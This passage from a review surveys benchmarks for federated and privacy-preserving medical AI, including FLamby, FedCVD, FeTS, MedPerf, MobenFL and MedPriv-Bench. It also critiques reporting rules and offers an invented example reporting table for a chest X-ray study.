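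The team also fixed the tuning procedure. They chose the network and its main settings by cross-validation on the pooled training data, then kept those settings for every other model and tuned only the settings specific to each federated method. They set the length of training by a formula. For example, if a pooled model needs 40 passes through 24,000 images, and there are four clients using batches of 20 and 100 batches per round, each client needs three rounds for one pass, so every federated method gets 120 rounds.

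Federated training matched pooled training only on the two small tabular datasets, where the models were linear. On the skin and kidney images, some federated methods beat models trained at one site but not the pooled model. On the other three datasets, collaboration showed no benefit.

The tuning rules may have contributed to this, because settings chosen on pooled data suit the pooled model best. A real federation couldn't choose its settings that way. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues also note that the limit on rounds may have ended training too early for some methods. On the lung CT scans, several methods failed completely, with a Dice score of zero, and the team could run each method only once.

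Dividing data by real site can still produce an easy benchmark. FLamby compared the differences between its clients with those in a random division of the same data. The kidney scans came from different groups of hospitals, yet their clients differed no more than random ones would. FLamby divides its lung scans by scanner manufacturer and its skin images by imaging system, so a client sometimes represents a type of machine rather than a hospital. This matters for anyone who wants to state a privacy guarantee for a whole hospital.

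FLamby includes one privacy experiment, which trained a model on the tabular heart dataset with differentially private federated averaging and plotted its accuracy against epsilon for several deltas. Accuracy fell as epsilon approached zero, as expected. The same experiment was not possible with the skin and brain baselines without changing the models, because the privacy software of the time could not handle some of their layers. FLamby includes no attacks and leaves privacy to future work.

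### FedCVD

*FedCVD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a similar benchmark for heart disease, built from data that seven institutions collected. One task is to assign up to 20 diagnoses to electrocardiograms from two Chinese sources, one German source and one American source. The other is to outline parts of the heart on ultrasound images from France, Qatar and the United States (Stanford).

For the electrocardiograms, the team compared the natural division with a random one and an artificially skewed one. Federated methods fell much further behind pooled training on the natural division than on either of the others. This directly supports the earlier suspicion that results on artificial clients are too optimistic.

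The ultrasound task is harder because the three sources labelled different parts of the heart. The French hospital outlined three structures, Stanford only the inner wall of the left ventricle, and Qatar only the outer wall. Everything unlabelled counts as background, so a model trained on the Stanford images without correction learns to treat the outer wall as background. To avoid this, the team ignored the unlabelled areas when training most of the models. The table gives Dice scores in percent for some of these models. The second row combines three models, and its average is calculated from their scores.

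| Model | France | Stanford | Qatar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the French data only | 88.2 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 66.1 |
| Each source's own model, on its own images | 88.2 | 88.9 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Federated averaging | 26.2 | 56.4 | 67.9 | 50.2 |
| FedInit | 83.5 | 81.6 | 73.4 | 79.5 |
| Pooled data, unlabelled areas ignored | 89.9 | 48.5 | 65.0 | 67.8 |
| Pooled data, unlabelled areas also used | 90.3 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 91.0 |

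FedInit, which gives each hospital its own starting point in every round, scored 29 points higher than federated averaging. The French hospital would have done much worse by joining a federation that used plain averaging than by training alone. Comparing FedInit with only the first pooled model would make federated learning appear almost 12 points better than pooling, but the second pooled model scored more than 11 points higher than FedInit.

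None of the federated methods beat a hospital's own model on that hospital's images. Their advantage was producing a single model that worked reasonably well at all three hospitals.

The paper describes the overall test set as the three hospitals' test sets combined, but its overall Dice scores equal the unweighted averages of the three hospitals' scores. Stanford supplied about 86% of the images. If every image counted equally, federated averaging would score about 56 and FedInit about 81, and the gap between them would shrink from 29 points to 25.

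The tuning rules weren't equal either. On the electrocardiograms, the team listed five learning rates for federated averaging, but 100 combinations of settings for FedSM, another federated method. FedSM scored only one point higher (68.9 against 67.9 on an F1 measure), and a search 20 times as large could produce that difference by luck.

Anyone who reuses the ultrasound data should also check that the split is by patient. The Qatar images are 2,349 video frames from 109 people, about 22 each, so a random 8:2 split of the frames would put frames from nearly everyone in both the training and test sets.

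FedCVD has had some use, since the heart disease review by Li and colleagues includes it among its 22 studies. FedCVD's developers say that it "does not include privacy metrics" and plan to add privacy components later.

### The FeTS challenge and MedPerf

FLamby and FedCVD both rely on data that anyone can download. The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, a competition in outlining brain tumours on MRI scans, also tested models at hospitals that kept their scans private. *OpenFL*, a paper on the software behind it, describes the 2021 edition as the first computational challenge on federated learning. In the first of its two parts, all teams used the same tumour-outlining network, set by the organisers, and competed on how to combine the hospitals' updates. In the second, the organisers sent finished models to hospitals around the world for testing.

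*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In the training part, adjusting each hospital's weight during training improved the models, and using only some of the hospitals in a round saved time. In the testing part, models did well on average across 32 institutions but failed on particular kinds of data. A test on scans from a few well-organised centres could easily have missed those failures.

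The challenge's 2021 edition used scans from the 2020 edition of BraTS, a yearly tumour competition. According to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, a review of tumour-outlining software, the challenge's 2024 edition used BraTS 2021 and drew six teams. The best method had mean Dice scores of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.75 for the three tumour regions. These scores can't be compared with those from 2021 to measure progress, because the scans are different.

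The MedPerf platform organised the testing. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* reports that the platform evaluated 41 models at 32 sites on six continents for FeTS. Smaller pilot studies covered brain tumours, the pancreas and recognising the stages of surgery. Organisers register a benchmark as three *containers*, software packages that run identically on any computer. One prepares the hospital's data, one holds the model and one calculates the scores. The hospital runs all three on its own machines and returns the scores.

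MedPerf still evaluated models but didn't train them in September 2026, when *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* compared it with platforms for federated training. Each new benchmark needs an administrator's approval. MedPerf protects test patients by keeping their scans in the hospital, but it doesn't test whether a model reveals anything about the patients whose data it was trained on.

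### Benchmarks that measure privacy

Three projects do score privacy in some way, and they measure different things.

*Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (Mao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents MobenFL, a benchmark covering 20 federated algorithms and 22 image datasets from 12 organs. They list MobenFL as evaluating accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and FLamby as evaluating only accuracy. Besides federated averaging, the algorithms fall into four groups: extra network parts, limits on local training, better ways of combining updates, and split learning, in which the server runs the later layers of the network. Differential privacy isn't one of the groups, so the benchmark is a better guide to how federated designs compare than to how much a given epsilon reduces performance.

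MobenFL's summary of how it divides data is also too brief for comparing benchmarks. Mao and colleagues describe both their own clients and FLamby's as "IID and No-IID", although FLamby's defining feature is that it divides data by real site.

Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *MedPriv-Bench*, look at language models that read a patient's notes before answering a question. The danger is an answer that gives no name but contains enough unusual details to identify the patient. To build the test, the team started from summaries of published case reports and took four steps:

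1. One language model inserts invented sensitive facts into a summary, such as a history of suicidal thoughts or living in a car.
2. A second writes a clinical question that is easier to answer well with those facts.
3. A third writes a model answer that balances usefulness with discretion.
4. Two more models check the result, and nurses and nursing students review a random fifth of what passes.

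The benchmark has 2,938 such cases. A language model grades each answer's usefulness from 0 to 5, and a smaller model checks whether the answer reveals any of the inserted facts. The table shows the results for Med42-v2-8B, one of the nine models in the study.

| Protection | Usefulness (0–5) | Answers with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 72.8% |
| Extra training on the benchmark's own examples | 4.25 | 38.9% |
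| Random changes to the chosen words | 3.03 | 20.5% |

The ranking is informative, but the reported leak rates are probably too high. Against human judgement, the automatic judge had a sensitivity of 90.7% and an F1 score of 75.3%, which imply a precision of about 64%. On a sample like the one used for that check, it would flag about 1.4 leaks for every real one. The extra training also taught the model the style of the reference answers later used to grade it, which may explain part of the gain in usefulness. Because the questions are written so that the secrets help in answering them, some conflict between usefulness and privacy is built into the test.

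The epsilon in the third row shouldn't be compared with those in earlier sections. It applies to each word fragment the model produces, so the total for a 200-fragment answer is 200 times as large. The method also picks each fragment at random from a shortlist of the most likely ones, and that shortlist depends on the patient's notes. A fragment that is on the shortlist only because of a secret in the notes can therefore still reveal the secret.

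The most demanding privacy test came from the privacy-enhancing technologies prize challenges, a competition that the US and British governments ran in 2022 and 2023. One track dealt with financial crime. In the other, teams built federated models to predict who would be infected in a pandemic. After the teams had submitted their systems, *red teams*, separate groups of specialists, tried to break the finalists' privacy protection. This avoids the problem of weak attacks described earlier, because the attackers knew how each defence worked and had a strong incentive to succeed. But the people in the pandemic track were simulated, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on real patients. A red team's success also depends on its skill and the time it has, so two entries are hard to compare unless the same team attacks both for equally long.

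| Benchmark | Data | What it measures about privacy |
|---|---|---|
| FLamby | Real patients, divided by site | Accuracy at several epsilons, on one small dataset |
| FedCVD | Real patients, divided by source | Nothing |
| FeTS | Real patients, many at their own hospitals | Nothing |
| MedPerf | Real patients at their own hospitals | Nothing about the model's training patients |
| MobenFL | 22 image datasets | A privacy score for federated algorithms |
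| MedPriv-Bench | Published cases with invented secrets | Secrets revealed in answers |
| US–UK prize | Simulated people | Whether red teams broke the protection |

The benchmarks with the most realistic hospital data measure accuracy, while the two with the most explicit privacy tests use invented people or invented secrets. None comes close to combining real hospital clients, a patient-level epsilon and a strong attack, with the possible exception of MobenFL. Readers would need to check which attacker and privacy unit its privacy score is based on.

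### Reporting rules

Most studies will never run on a shared benchmark, so good reporting has to make up the difference. Mohammadi and colleagues end their review of differential privacy with four recommendations:

1. Report the model's performance both with and without privacy protection.
2. State epsilon, delta and the accounting method.
3. Report performance at several epsilons.
4. Describe the network, the size of the dataset, any pretraining and the other training settings.

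A paper could follow all four and still leave out the privacy unit, which can matter more than epsilon, as the X-ray examples showed. The list also omits attack tests, though the review criticises such tests elsewhere. Of the 19 attack evaluations the review tabulates, nine test membership inference and only one tests whether an attacker can tell that a particular client took part. Many of the 19 leave out details such as the batch size or which gradients the attacker could see.

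General checklists for medical AI cover the medical side of these studies. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for studies of prediction models, including data sources, sample size, differences between hospitals, fairness and code sharing. CLAIM, a medical imaging checklist updated in 2024, covers how researchers de-identified the data and whether training and test data are separated by image, patient or institution. Answering that last item properly would expose most of the leakage described earlier. Neither checklist has an item for epsilon, delta, the privacy unit or attack results.

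Newer guidance is incomplete. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI published in 2025, recommends protecting privacy but doesn't set a format for reporting privacy guarantees. The consensus framework for synthetic data and NIST's SP 800-226 each cover one family of methods, and *Metrics Reloaded* covers accuracy on images. No guideline written for federated or differentially private medical AI is as well established as TRIPOD+AI or CLAIM.

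A new checklist wouldn't be enough without some way to make people fill it in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results from AI models of all kinds. In 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, the results came from only one organisation. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. Most of these results are not medical, but there is little reason to expect medical papers to do better unprompted. Reuel's team collects the information automatically from existing records and accepts incomplete entries, on the grounds that developers have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

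### A one-page reporting table

The table below combines the recommendations above with the checks from earlier sections. The study is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and use | Flag pneumonia on chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those first |
| Data | 48,000 X-rays of 30,000 patients, 2019–2023; public file list, version 1.2 |
| Clients | Five real hospitals with 9,000, 7,500, 6,000, 4,500 and 3,000 patients; one server simulated the training |
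| Split | By patient: 21,000 for training, 3,000 for validation, 6,000 for testing (600 with pneumonia) |
| External test | A sixth hospital: 2,000 patients, 200 with pneumonia |
| Starting weights | Public X-rays from another country; a search found no shared images |
| Tuning | 12 settings for each model and baseline, all tried on the public X-rays |
| Privacy unit | One patient with all their images; neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a patient |
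| Epsilon and delta | 1, 3 and 8 for the whole training run; delta 0.000001 |
| Noise | Multipliers of 42.5, 15.5 and 6.5; clipping norm 1 for each patient's combined gradient |
| Sampling and steps | All training patients in each of 100 steps |
| Accountant | Exact formula for Gaussian noise |
| Who adds the noise | The server, after secure aggregation; its operator can see the sum without noise |
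| Outside the guarantee | The 3,000 validation patients, whose data set the alarm threshold |
| Attack | LiRA on 500 planted X-rays with wrong labels; 64 comparison models; the attacker has the final model and the full record |
| Errors at the threshold (epsilon 3, sixth hospital) | 50 of 200 cases missed; 450 false alarms among 1,800 healthy patients |
| Calibration and subgroups (same test) | Intercept 0.05, slope 0.93; sensitivity 76% for men, 74% for women |
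| Repeats | Five runs of each model; standard deviation of the AUC at most 0.005 |
| Cost | 8.8 gigabytes sent and received by each hospital, before encryption |

The results fit in a second table. The attack columns give the share of planted records that an attacker finds at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | AUC, five hospitals | AUC, sixth hospital | Attack: proven limit | Attack: measured |
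|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no noise | 0.91 | 0.87 | None | 62% |
| Federated, no noise | 0.90 | 0.87 | None | 60% |
| Federated, epsilon 8 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 21.5% | 9% |
| Federated, epsilon 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Federated, epsilon 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| One hospital's own model (average) | 0.85 | 0.79 | None | Not tested |

A reader can use these entries to check the epsilon. Every patient takes part in all 100 steps, so the total mu is √100/15.5, or 0.645, which corresponds to an epsilon of 3.0 at the stated delta. To compare this study with one that used a delta of 0.00001, the reader can recalculate epsilon, which comes to about 2.65.

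The tables also help a hospital decide whether to join, a choice that may be less clear from an abstract. At an epsilon of 3, a hospital that joins gains only 0.01 in AUC on patients like its own, but 0.04 at a new hospital. At an epsilon of 1, it would do better with its own model in both places, though that model would have no privacy guarantee if the hospital released it. The row on who adds the noise shows that hospitals that join must trust the server operator.

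### Objections to shared benchmarks

**Teams can overfit to a public test set, even without cheating.** Suppose 100 teams enter models that are each right 85% of the time, and the test has 500 images. Chance alone typically moves a score by 1.6 points, so if the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 100 will score about 89%, four points above its true accuracy.

Secret labels and a limit on submissions reduce the problem. *MedBench v4* (2025), a Chinese benchmark for medical language models, keeps all its answers on the server, draws randomised test questions from a rotating set and limits how often a team may submit. FLamby and FedCVD lack these protections because anyone can download their test data. When the questions rotate, new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the organisers rerun the old models.

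**Large models may have been pretrained on the public images.** BioViL-T was pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, and RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert. This overlap can raise test accuracy, and it also undermines the privacy test. If a model's pretraining included every patient, the attack has no true non-members to compare with.

Benchmark organisers can require a list of pretraining datasets, but some developers don't know or won't say. It is safer to test on scans taken after the model's release or on scans that have never left a hospital. MedPerf makes the second option possible.

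**No single benchmark score can serve every clinical use.** *InclusionMed* (2026) combined many medical benchmarks into an equally weighted index and tested 22 models on it. Ten did better at communicating with patients than at making clinical decisions, so the best model for one job may not be the best for the other. Scores on three tests of medical knowledge had also bunched near the top, so they no longer separate the models.

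*From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT*, a review of AI for PET/CT cancer scans, notes that success in tumour-outlining competitions applies to the conditions of the competition, and that small lesions and uncommon cancers remain difficult. A benchmark can still answer a narrow question well, such as which private training method loses least accuracy on a given task. Organisers need to report results separately for each task, without naming an overall winner, and retire tests that have become too easy.

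**Hospitals often can't share test data.** FeTS showed that researchers can instead send models to hospitals for testing. Each hospital then has to label its scans to a common standard and run the software, and small hospitals may not have the staff. Other people also have to trust the results without being able to inspect the images. A hospital's scores can reveal a little about its patients, like the daily HIV count in the earlier example. Publishing results only for large groups, and updating them rarely, mostly avoids this.

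Attacks improve after a benchmark is fixed, so a model that resists the 2026 version of an attack may be vulnerable to a better one in 2028. A correctly calculated epsilon doesn't go out of date in this way, which is a good reason to report it alongside attack results.

For the measured part, organisers can keep every submitted model together with its training program, run each new attack on the old entries and publish the results under a new version number. Scores from different versions should never share a column. Rerunning the old entries would take considerable computation, because each new attack may need its own set of comparison models, but without it the older defences would still be judged on their results against weaker attacks.
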